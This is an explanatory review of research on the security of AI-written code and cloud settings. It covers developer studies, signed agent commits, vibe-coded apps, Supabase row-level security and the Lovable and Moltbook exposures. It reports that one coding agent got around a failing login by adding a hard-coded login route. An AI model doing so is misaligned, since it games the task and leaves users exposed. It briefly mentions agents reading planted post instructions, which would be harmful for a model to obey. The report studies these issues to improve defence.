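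Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked it to review the finished code, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. The other had received code that accepted any certificate, the same mistake that spread through Android apps, and Copilot corrected it when asked to double-check the security.

Mousavi and colleagues later added a similar request to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated connection standard, and 42% of the cases where a certificate check was missing. It left most of the flaws in the Gmail task uncorrected.

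### What professionals say they check

Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and read 190 Reddit posts and comments for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Most of the professionals said they mistrusted AI-written code, but nearly all used it.

The developers usually checked suggested code in the same order. Almost all said they read it first, and many then ran it and fixed whatever didn't work. About half said a colleague reviewed the code before it became part of the program, and many also used tests or scanners. When reading the code, most looked for functional mistakes rather than security flaws, and one said they didn't check security at all.

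Some developers thought the AI's code had almost no effect on security, because they only asked for short pieces or didn't use the code in finished products. One said of such small functions that "they don't have security concerns at all". But the login query is only one line, so even short code can be risky.

These are the developers' own accounts, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. The group was also unusually confident about security, averaging 55 points on a questionnaire about secure programming, compared with 24 for an earlier sample of freelancers. Ordinary developers may therefore check suggestions less.

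Glas, Nirschl and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on novices in *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper that draws on earlier research. They argue that beginners skip security checks because they don't know what to look for, and so judge code by whether it works. They also say that experienced developers overestimate their ability to spot flaws, citing the interviews by Klemmer and colleagues, but those interviews didn't test that ability. The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues is better evidence, because it compared what developers believed about their code with the flaws in it.

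### Possible reasons for accepting the code

Working code gives developers a reason to stop checking for problems. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, one participant received insecure code for signing messages. The code was also missing a line, and the error message showed what to add. The participant added it, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. In an example from Glas and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a file upload page that worked but let visitors overwrite other files. Researchers have often observed developers relying on working code in this way, but none of these experiments isolated how much it affects their decisions to accept suggestions.

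There is less evidence that developers trust code more when it looks polished. One of Perry and colleagues' participants trusted the assistant because "it used library functions". Some professionals interviewed by Klemmer and colleagues complained that assistants sound confident even when they are wrong. Testing this explanation would require showing developers the same flaw in neat and in clumsy code, which none of these studies did.

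*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code, such as an outdated way to protect passwords. Developers often trusted the code, but fewer used it when they had security prompts and guidelines.

Many developers also lack the knowledge to judge a suggestion. Some programmers who had copied insecure forum code gave the same reason. In Perry and colleagues' database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their editor, while those with experience copied 7%. For encryption, the figures were 22% and 9%, but the other three tasks showed little or no difference. One participant who was weak at JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

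People who know less may ask for more help with code they can't check. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who write code, less experienced programmers tend to use AI for tasks they feel less able to do alone. Jost and colleagues found that experienced programmers wrote more secure code, which also fits this explanation. But experienced programmers may differ from beginners in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that knowledge caused the differences.

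Developers who know about a vulnerability don't always ask a coding assistant to avoid it. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers, then watched them do security-related tasks with Gemini CLI, a coding agent. None included security requirements in their first request, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview. Neither years of experience nor having started before AI tools became common reliably predicted how well they did.

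Time pressure is another plausible reason. Bappy and colleagues found that developers now tend to think about security when they review the code, when they are also under pressure to finish. But a lack of time can't explain everything, because developers in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment submitted insecure code even though, on average, they finished well before the two-hour limit for both tasks. Their pay was fixed, so they had little reason to keep working. None of these experiments varied the deadline between developers to measure its effect.

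Agents also change what the developer has to judge. Developers who ask an agent for a login page only describe what the page should do, then approve the change as a whole. They don't have to decide how to put the visitor's text into a database query, as they would if they wrote the query by hand. Bappy and colleagues conclude that agents move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. They also found that developers trusted routine and security-critical code about equally, and that the agent did not indicate which was riskier.

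This explanation comes from observing and interviewing a small number of developers, with no comparison group. A direct test would show developers the same flaw either in a one-line completion or in a large change, and compare how often they accept it in each case.

Some of the developers had come up with their own precautions. They limited what the agent was allowed to do, saved prompts with security instructions for reuse, or got the code working and then asked the agent whether any security problems remained.

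### Developers who keep close control

Some developers accept agents' work less readily. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use agents on tasks of their own choice and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", or trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

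Nine of the 13 developers let an agent write code in their own area of expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. The developers also kept the changes small. Two had plans with more than 70 steps, but they never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and the few who mentioned security-critical code mostly considered agents unsuitable for it.

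The developers knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Huang and colleagues invited people to the survey through GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% responded. The researchers also didn't check whether the resulting code was secure. The study shows that some experienced developers read everything an agent writes, but not how common this is or how many flaws they catch.

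Even in this group, the habit depended on how well the developer knew the subject. Three developers working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and didn't necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. Two of them refused to install packages that the agent suggested, which is a useful defence against invented package names. One of those two was building a login system and checked it by using its interface, but code with an injection flaw can easily pass that test.

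## How much insecure assistant code is found in repositories and live applications?

The experiments with developers show that people accept insecure suggestions, but they don't measure how much of that code ends up in software that others use. To find out, researchers have searched public repositories, vulnerability records and live websites. They first have to identify which code an AI wrote, which is hard because it looks much like any other code. Every method misses some AI-written code, and most also include code that a person wrote.

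### How to tell that an assistant wrote the code

The simplest sign that code was written with an assistant is a comment crediting the tool. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "with GitHub Copilot". This method finds only code whose programmers chose to mention the tool. They suspect that these programmers were more often students, less experienced developers or people who document their work carefully. The sample could therefore make AI-written code look worse than it usually is if it has too many beginners, or better if it has too many careful documenters.

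A comment also doesn't show where the AI's code ends. Schreiber and Tippe attributed all the code below the comment to the tool, but the median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, so a person may have written some of the flawed code.

Coding agents often sign their work. Some commit from a bot account of their own, and others add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit's description:

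```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Such signatures are reliable evidence that an assistant helped write a commit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked 100 signed commits by hand and confirmed 99, and the repository of the last one had disappeared. But the developer may have edited the code before committing it, and a signature doesn't show which lines are the developer's and which are the assistant's. Code that a developer accepted from a completion tool or pasted from a chat window usually has no signature, and developers can remove the trailers that agents add.

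Configuration files are weaker evidence, because a folder named `.claude` shows that someone set up Claude Code for the project but not which lines it wrote. Names can also mislead, since Claude and Devin are first names too. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in the repairs listed in security advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities). Their search matched 498 advisories, but they discarded 29 because the name belonged to a person. For another 21, the only evidence of an agent was a configuration or instruction file.

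Statistical detectors examine the code itself, so in principle they can find AI-written code that nobody labelled as such. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, combined five detectors designed for ordinary text. On a test set that was half AI-written, the combination had a precision of 71.6% and a recall of 72.2%, which implies that it also mislabelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written.

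With that error rate, a project with no AI-written code would appear to be 29% AI-written. The detector labelled 25% of the Java files in the real projects that Wang and colleagues examined as AI-written, which is less than false alarms alone would produce if the test's error rate applied to them. Wang and colleagues also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that year. All the human code in the test set dated from 2008 to 2010, so the detector's score may partly reflect how programming has changed since then.

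Labelling errors usually make AI-written and human code look more alike than they are. Suppose that 30% of files are AI-written, and that 10% of these have a flaw, compared with 5% of human files (invented figures). With this detector's error rates, only about half of the files labelled as AI-written would be correctly labelled. The flaw rate would be 7.6% in files labelled as AI-written and 5.7% in files labelled as human, so the AI rate would look about a third higher when it is actually twice as high. Missing signatures have a similar effect when researchers treat all unsigned code as human. A detector can also create a difference where none exists, for example if it tends to mistake repetitive web code for AI-written code and web code has more flaws regardless of who wrote it.

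### Files that credit an AI tool

Schreiber and Tippe's February 2024 search returned 82,413 results. They removed duplicates, documents and languages they could not scan, and kept only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which left 7,703 files. In 586 of these, the search phrase was not in a comment. In nearly half of those 586, it was in a line of code that imports something "from" a package.

The scanner CodeQL found at least one weakness in 861 of the other 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript. More than 90% of the files credited ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about the other tools. For example, CodeQL flagged none of the files that credited Amazon's assistant, but only 30 of them were in these three languages.

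The 12.1% figure could understate or overstate how much of the code is insecure. CodeQL can miss most of the flaws that people find by reading, as an earlier test of Copilot's code showed. The researchers also scanned each file separately from the rest of its project, so CodeQL could not follow a user's input from one file to another. But some of the weaknesses it reported, such as failing to close a file after use, are hardly security problems in most programs. The code also dates from early 2024, before agents became common.

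### What agents' commits add, and how long it stays

A scan of a finished file can't show who introduced a flaw, so Liu and colleagues scanned the code just before and just after each signed commit. They attributed a warning to the AI tool if it appeared only after the commit and on a line that the commit had changed.

One study examined about 302,600 commits signed by Claude, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini or Cognition's agent Devin in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, but 89% of these were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. Only 22,687 issues (4.7%) concerned security, and they came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of those examined.

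The most common security warning, with 8,677 cases, was for possible path traversal through the same Node.js functions that made the old file server snippet unsafe. The scanner flags a risky pattern, but many of these programs may never pass a visitor's text to the function. Liu and colleagues describe the security issues they found as a mixture of real vulnerabilities and unsafe habits, but don't say how many there were of each.

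One of their examples shows the difference. In a project called hysteria2, Copilot wrote code to stop a background service, roughly like this:

```
subprocess.run("systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service", shell=True)
```

The setting `shell=True` passes the text to the computer's command line, which treats some characters as instructions. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and begins another. If part of the text came from a visitor, the visitor could add a semicolon and their own command, an attack called command injection. Nobody could exploit this line because its command is fixed, but a later developer might have added a service name from a web form to it. Again with Copilot's help, a developer eventually replaced the line with a version that passes each part of the command separately. The study doesn't report how long the original line had been there.

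Liu and colleagues then found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the project. The rate was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), which suggests that developers who remove an issue mostly do so early.

The 22.7% survival rate covers all types of issue, and the study gives no separate rate for security flaws. Developers may remove security flaws faster because they matter more, or more slowly because they are harder to spot than problems like an unused variable. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted the file for an unrelated reason.

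How long these flaws remain in the code varies widely. A likely SQL injection flaw that Copilot added to a Microsoft project lasted several weeks. In December 2024, Devin added a web request to a search tool's code without a time limit, so the program could wait forever for a reply. The request was still in the latest version the researchers examined.

### Published vulnerabilities

Other researchers start with known vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs and used their detector to classify the vulnerable code as written by a person or an AI tool. They also ran the detector on commits made between 2022 and mid-2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects.

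More than 75% of the vulnerabilities were attributed to people. The AI-labelled ones were about as severe as the others, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-labelled vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human-labelled ones.

The AI share of vulnerabilities is less than 25%. In its own test, the detector mislabelled at least that share of human files as AI-written, so these figures can't establish how many vulnerabilities AI tools caused. The results also conflict. In every programming language, AI introduced a larger share of vulnerabilities than it repaired, but in the timeline it mostly repaired a larger share than it introduced.

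The paper's abstract also claims that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, and that AI-introduced flaws last longer and spread further when review is shallow. Both claims are plausible, but the body of the paper gives no figures for either, so they remain hypotheses.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools, identifies AI-written commits by the tools' signatures instead of with a detector. For each published vulnerability, the system looks for the commit that fixed it, then uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, a language model works out what the vulnerability is and then judges whether the commit caused it, according to the project's description of its method.

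The latest count, which covers May 2025 to 24 March 2026, found 78 vulnerabilities traced to AI among 46,831 advisories, 43 of them high or critical in severity. This doesn't mean that AI caused only 0.2% of the vulnerabilities, because just 24% of the advisories had a known repair and the system could not trace the rest. Tracing may fail even when there is a repair. For example, developers often repair a missing permission check just by adding new lines, which leaves no obvious old line to trace. The system also can't attribute a flaw to AI if the original commit had no AI signature.

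In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated that the real number of cases was five to ten times the count, which then stood at 74. That would mean roughly 400 to 800 cases. Zhao based the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and seems to have been mostly AI-written. Someone had removed most of the traces of AI use, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases there. The estimate depends on how typical such projects are.

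The monthly figures rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Part of this rise may come from more AI-written code, but people were also reporting far more vulnerabilities of every kind. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub in 2026 up to late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the overall growth in CVEs partly to cleared backlogs and closer inspection of projects that few people had examined before.

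A few projects can also account for much of a list this short. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's front page concern OpenClaw. One is another path traversal flaw, in which a file name from a chat service could make the program write outside its temporary folder.

### Two hundred live applications

Vulnerability records mostly cover software that other people install, and contain little about the small websites that people now build by describing them to an AI tool and publish without reading the code. Deng, Fan and Meng examined 200 of these sites in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026).

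The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a platform that builds whole applications from a description. They found 74,800 repositories and discarded those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or meant only as examples. They counted an application as vibe-coded if an AI tool made its first commit and AI tools wrote at least 90% of both its commits and its lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, typically with about 8,250 lines of code in 100 files. The median time from first to last commit was just over eight days.

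Nearly all of them (8,695) were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers chose 200 of the 984 at random.

The researchers had two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audit each application twice, with different security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports, which came down to 2,125 possible vulnerabilities after the researchers merged duplicates and confirmed that AI tools had introduced the code. Another agent then traced each possible attack through the code and tried a harmless version on the live site, which left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers checked each candidate by hand and counted the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

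At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The vulnerable applications had a median of six each, and the researchers rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities high or critical. These were the most common types:

| Type of flaw | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
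|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |
| Misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |

Broken access control usually comes from a missing permission check. One of the live sites, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information this way. It also had a command injection flaw that gave an attacker full control of the server.

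Deng and colleagues tried to work out how each flaw arose from the code, its history and its comments. They attributed 63% of the flaws to missing knowledge, where neither the user nor the agent recognised a security requirement, and another 23% to putting a working result first. In one application, the login service returned an error, and the agent got around it by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password.

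The remaining 14% were cases where the agent had started on a protection and not finished it. One agent wrote a check for new web addresses but left 11 older ones open. Another wrote a login function like this one (simplified):

```
const user = await findUser(email)
// TODO: check the password once the database has a password field
login(user)
```

Nobody came back to the note, and the live site logged in anyone who typed a registered email address.

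This is the best evidence so far on live applications, because the researchers chose them at random and confirmed the flaws. To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the results, and found nothing new. But the sample covers only a narrow part of AI-assisted development. All the applications had public source code and almost no human-written code, and some may be demonstrations with few users. A company whose developers read and test what an agent writes could have a much lower rate.

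### Why 12% of files and 91% of applications can both be accurate

These studies count different things:

| Study | Unit | How the researchers found flaws | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Commit signed by an AI tool | Scanner, before and after | 1.7% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | File that credits an AI tool | Scanner | 12.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Project with such commits | Scanner, before and after | 26% |
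| Deng and colleagues | Live vibe-coded application | AI audits, attacks and human checks | 91% |

The two rows from Liu and colleagues come from the same data. 1.7% of the commits introduced a security issue, but 26% of the projects had at least one such commit, because each project had many commits.

The same thing happens with files. If each file has a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, and the files are independent, the chance that a program with *n* files has at least one is

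1 − 0.879ⁿ

The chance that at least one file contains a flaw is 90% for 18 files and more than 99.9% for 100 files, the typical size of the vibe-coded applications. Real flaws tend to cluster in certain files, which lowers the chance, but the calculation shows that the two results don't conflict.

The 200 live applications had an average of about six vulnerabilities each. If a typical application has 100 files, at most about 6% of them were vulnerable, and fewer if some files had more than one flaw. On that assumption, the live applications look no worse per file than the files that credit ChatGPT.

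That comparison is only rough, because the detectors differ too. CodeQL matches known patterns, and a missing permission check has no fixed pattern, because who should see which page depends on the application. Such flaws were the largest group in the live applications. On the other hand, Schreiber and Tippe counted every weakness CodeQL reported, while Deng and colleagues dropped flaws they didn't consider exploitable. The samples are also about two years apart and come from different kinds of project.

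The 91% figure is more useful to someone about to publish an application that an agent built in a week, and the 12.1% is closer to what a team might see when it runs a scanner on individual files. Neither figure measures the share of AI-written code that is insecure.

### Is human-written code any better?

That table has no comparable rates for human-written code. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so commits without an AI signature may not be human-written. They found that AI-signed commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. This ratio doesn't show that AI tools are worse than people, because people also add more code than they repair.

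Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the vibe-coded applications they studied, and they list this beside OWASP's figure of 3.7% for ordinary applications. They warn against comparing the two directly, because the datasets cover different software and the flaws were found by different methods. Their method, four AI audits and a human check, would probably find more flaws in human-written applications too.

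*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between code from agents and code from people. It covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest eight types of weakness, including SQL injection and passwords written into the code. This search worked only on the 8,933 pull requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

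Agents did slightly better than people, with at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of their pull requests, compared with 4.6% of human ones. Most of the difference came from passwords and keys written into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and from commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). No type of weakness was significantly more common in the agents' work.

The agents differed more from each other than from people. Cursor had the lowest rate, at 1.6%, and Claude Code the highest, at 9.5%. But Claude Code's rate is based on only 241 pull requests. Their median size was 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's pull requests, and a larger change has more places for a pattern to appear. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and the human group were negligible.

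Kraishan also checked how often developers reversed a change within 90 days of accepting it. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The other three agents had rates close to the human one. This is only a rough measure of quality. Kraishan searched for messages about reversals in the later history of the file that each change altered most, so the 
count could include reversals of someone else's change to the same file. Developers also reverse changes for many reasons unrelated to security.

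The comparison between human and agent pull requests is uneven. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from those projects. The overall rates also include agent pull requests from other projects, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the security-sensitive ones for themselves. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contain code from a completion tool or a chatbot.

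Searching for text patterns is also a crude way to find flaws. An early version of Kraishan's search for path traversal also matched harmless lines that import a neighbouring file, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. More importantly, none of the eight patterns covers missing permission checks, the most common type of flaw in the live applications. An agent could therefore avoid hard-coded passwords more reliably than people do and still leave restricted pages open to everyone.

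The field evidence doesn't show whether agents' code is generally more or less secure than human code. Experiments that gave an assistant to only some developers are better suited to that question because the researchers controlled the task, but their results were mixed.

Agents also let people produce more code, so a lower rate may not mean fewer flaws. At the rates Kraishan measured, a team using agents would add more of these suspicious patterns in total if it opened more than about 1.6 times as many pull requests as it had without them.

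## How do insecure cloud settings reach production, and what stops them?

Settings outside a program control who can connect to its database, which stored files are public and what each server may do. More than a third of the 200 live vibe-coded applications had at least one misconfiguration.

A flaw in code usually affects one feature, and an attacker has to find an input that triggers it. A bad setting can open everything behind it to an ordinary request. This line is from a firewall rule for Terraform, a widely used tool for infrastructure as code:

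```
cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
```

A Terraform line that opens a firewall to every IP address lets any computer on the internet connect. If the firewall protects a database with a weak password, every record in the database is at risk. Terraform accepts the line because some servers should be public, and the application keeps working because its own server can still connect.

Colleagues may also never see the setting. A team that keeps its settings in files can review them in a pull request, but if a developer changes a setting on the cloud provider's website or inside the database, there is nothing in the repository to review.

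### A public key and a missing rule

Suppose the online shop from the login example keeps its customers' names, email addresses and home addresses in a table called `profiles`. The database runs on Supabase, a service that lets web pages query a database directly, without a server program in between. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, Supabase is especially popular for vibe-coded applications because it is easy to set up.

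Every request to the database has to include a key, so the shop's web page contains one, and any visitor can copy it. Supabase designed the key to be public, and it only identifies the project. Protecting the data depends on row-level security, a database feature that checks each row of a table against a rule before anyone can read or change it.

An assistant writes the profile page with this request (simplified):

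```
supabase.from("profiles").select("*").eq("user_id", user.id)
```

It asks for the rows in `profiles` that belong to the logged-in customer. The developer logs in as two test customers, sees the right profile each time and publishes the site. But the request comes from the visitor's browser, where the visitor can change it. An attacker copies the key and leaves out the condition:

```
curl "https://shop.example/rest/v1/profiles?select=name,email,address" -H "apikey: PUBLIC_KEY"
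```

If row-level security is off, the database returns the details of every customer. PostgreSQL, the database software behind Supabase, leaves it off by default for new tables.

Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, from a company that sells protection for AI-built applications, gives the repair for such a table. Here it is with a plainer name for the rule:

```
ALTER TABLE profiles ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

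CREATE POLICY "Customers read their own profile"
ON profiles FOR SELECT
USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The `ALTER TABLE` command turns on row-level security, so the database returns only the rows that a rule allows. The `CREATE POLICY` command adds a rule that lets a visitor read a row only if its `user_id` matches `auth.uid()`, the ID of the logged-in user. The database takes this ID from a signed token that the visitor can't forge. An attacker with only the public key has no such ID and gets an empty list. If customers should be able to change their address, the table needs another rule for updates.

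The table shows why testing the shop's own page doesn't reveal the problem.

| Row-level security | Customer's profile page | Stranger with the public key |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Works | Gets every customer's details |
| On, with no rule | Empty | Gets nothing |
| On, with the rule `USING (true)` | Works | Gets every customer's details |
| On, with the owner-only rule | Works | Gets nothing |

Turning on row-level security without adding a policy is safe, but it is the only setup that looks broken, because the page comes up empty. A developer may respond by writing `USING (true)`, which gives everyone access to every row. The page works again, and a tool that only checks whether row-level security is on finds nothing wrong.

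### How often misconfigurations lead to breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, so the total excludes exposed databases that nobody is known to have accessed. The report defines a misconfiguration as putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls.

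Verizon counts misconfiguration among "miscellaneous errors", which together caused 1,750 of the breaches, or 8%. Misconfiguration alone caused fewer, because the group also includes lost devices and data sent to the wrong person. Security researchers usually discover the data stores that misconfiguration leaves open, and Verizon doesn't know how often someone else copied the data first.

Errors caused 25% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report and 12% in the 2025 one. Verizon collected much more data on extortion and ransomware for the 2025 report, which makes everything else a smaller part of the total. The drop therefore doesn't show that people have become more careful, and the 2025 report describes errors as causing breaches slightly more often than the year before.

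Verizon's better-known figures on how attackers get in leave out these errors, because they exclude breaches that an employee caused by mistake or by misusing their access. In the 20,023 breaches the figures cover, attackers started by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% and by abusing login credentials in 13%. Most of the exploited vulnerabilities were in products from outside suppliers, so the 31% doesn't measure flaws in companies' own code.

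Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) counts only cases where an attacker used a misconfiguration to get in. Attackers got in this way in 21.0% of incidents on Google's own cloud in the second half of 2025. Mandiant, Google's investigation service, also handles incidents on other companies' clouds and online services. In its cases from the same six months, misconfiguration accounted for 7%, while stolen credentials, phishing and other identity problems accounted for 83%. Google describes the data from its own cloud as a subset of what it observed, so neither misconfiguration percentage is a rate for cloud users in general.

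These datasets seldom record who or what wrote the setting. Verizon notes whether the person responsible was a developer, a system administrator or another employee, but not whether an assistant suggested the setting. The figures therefore show how much harm misconfigurations do, but not how many of them came from AI.

### What assistants write when asked for infrastructure

Tests of generated files come closer to measuring the assistants' share. For *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, Flood (2026) gave 27 models and coding tools 730 programming requests that did not mention security. IOActive, the security consultancy where Flood works, checked the results with its own static detectors. The requests asked for ordinary code and several kinds of infrastructure file, such as Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions for building a container.

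| Type of file | Files flagged |
|---|---|
| Dockerfile | 396 of 405 (97.8%) |
| Groovy, for pipelines that build and deploy software | 106 of 135 (78.5%) |
| Terraform | 310 of 432 (71.8%) |
| YAML, a general format for settings | 1,498 of 3,078 (48.7%) |
| All 27 languages and formats | 9,468 of 19,710 (48.0%) |

The Terraform files for cloud databases were flagged most often (49 of 54). The models often exposed the database to the internet, used weak credentials or turned off encryption. Flood reports that 57.5% of files for containers, deployment pipelines and similar systems were vulnerable, but only 5.7% of files for messaging and for the connections between services.

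The 97.8% seems to include files that had some protection and got a middle grade in Flood's scoring, so it doesn't mean that attackers could break into nearly every container. The figures for each language add up to 48% of all files, while Flood reports that only 31.6% got the lowest grade and 52.6% got full marks. Some of the paper's other totals are also inconsistent. It gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places.

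The 405 Dockerfiles also came from just 15 requests, each given to all 27 models and tools. A single detector could produce a flagged rate near 100% if it checked for a precaution that models almost always leave out. Still, only nine Dockerfiles passed, so even the best model or tool had at least six of its 15 flagged.

*AI is writing more of your Terraform*, an article by Sonar, which sells code scanners, summarises a test of six models on 153 infrastructure tasks, mostly in Amazon's CloudFormation format. Depending on the model, between 20.8% and 30.2% of the generated files deployed successfully at the first attempt. Only 8.4% met the security policies of Checkov, a scanner for infrastructure files.

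Sonar blames old training data, permissive defaults and a lack of information about what the user intends. The lack of information is a particular problem for settings, because a request for "a database for my shop" implies a good deal about what the database should store but almost nothing about which computers should be able to reach it.

Most of the files in that test failed to deploy, but that may not keep insecure settings out of production. A developer or an agent will normally keep correcting a file until it deploys, which doesn't necessarily make it safer. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz had seven models write Terraform for 17 scenarios on Amazon's cloud and checked the files with Checkov and another scanner, Trivy. Whether a model wrote valid files had little to do with whether its files met the security rules.

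All these tests used models that are now at least a few releases old. They also used scanners to judge the results, so scanner errors affect the rates.

### Lovable, Moltbook and Tea

When such settings cause an incident, it can be hard to establish what part AI played. One of the clearest cases involves the application builder Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding in March 2025 that applications built with Lovable often lacked secure row-level security rules. As in the shop example, the pages connected directly to the database, and anyone with the public key could read other people's data. In some applications, an attacker could also write to the database.

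More than 170 applications were exposed, according to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* by Superblocks, which sells a competing product. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment status and keys for other services. In one case, an outsider could have changed an application's payment settings.

The same flaw appeared in many applications from one AI platform, Lovable, which is strong evidence that AI played a role. It doesn't show whether the model wrote bad rules or started from a flawed Lovable template. Palmer's technical overview, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attributes the flaw to insufficient rules by default, which fits either explanation.

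Lovable disputes that this was its vulnerability. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records the company's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Under the CVE rules, the answer depends on whether the missing protection was an insecure default or the customer's choice. Lovable's argument would be stronger if its customers were database administrators, because someone who asks for an application in plain English may never have heard of row-level security and can hardly have chosen to leave it off.

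Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same flaw in January 2026. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a Supabase key in the site's JavaScript and used it to retrieve the agents' names and login tokens from the database. The flaw exposed about 4.75 million records, including 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained users' keys for other services, such as OpenAI. Anyone could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the agents reading it.

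Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes over just under three hours, because row-level security has to be turned on for each table. The first fix protected three tables but left others open, including those with private messages. After the second, the researchers could still change a post. They then found another open table with 29,631 email addresses.

The founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all the code. According to SecurityBrief UK, he said so before Wiz published its findings, so he wasn't using AI as an excuse. His statement is good evidence of how the site was built, but there is less evidence of how the database setting was chosen. A founder who writes no code may still have set up the database by hand, and Wiz's account doesn't include what the assistant wrote or whether it gave a warning.

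In July 2025, intruders took about 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and identity documents, from Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated. The images were in cloud storage that had no access control. The breach shows the danger of open storage, but it isn't evidence about coding assistants. Many people online blamed vibe coding without citing any commit, log or statement from the developers. The company said the images came from an old storage system with data from users who had joined before February 2024, a year before the term "vibe coding" existed. An assistant could still have suggested the setting, since ChatGPT and Copilot were already popular by then.

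### Keys in public commits

The key in the shop's web page was harmless by design, but most keys are not. A secret key can give whoever holds it full access to a database or a cloud account. If a developer commits one to a public repository, the owner has to cancel it, because the repository's history still contains the key even after the line is deleted.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of public commits grew by about 43%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than in 2024. Owners are slow to cancel leaked secrets. Of those that worked when they leaked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures.

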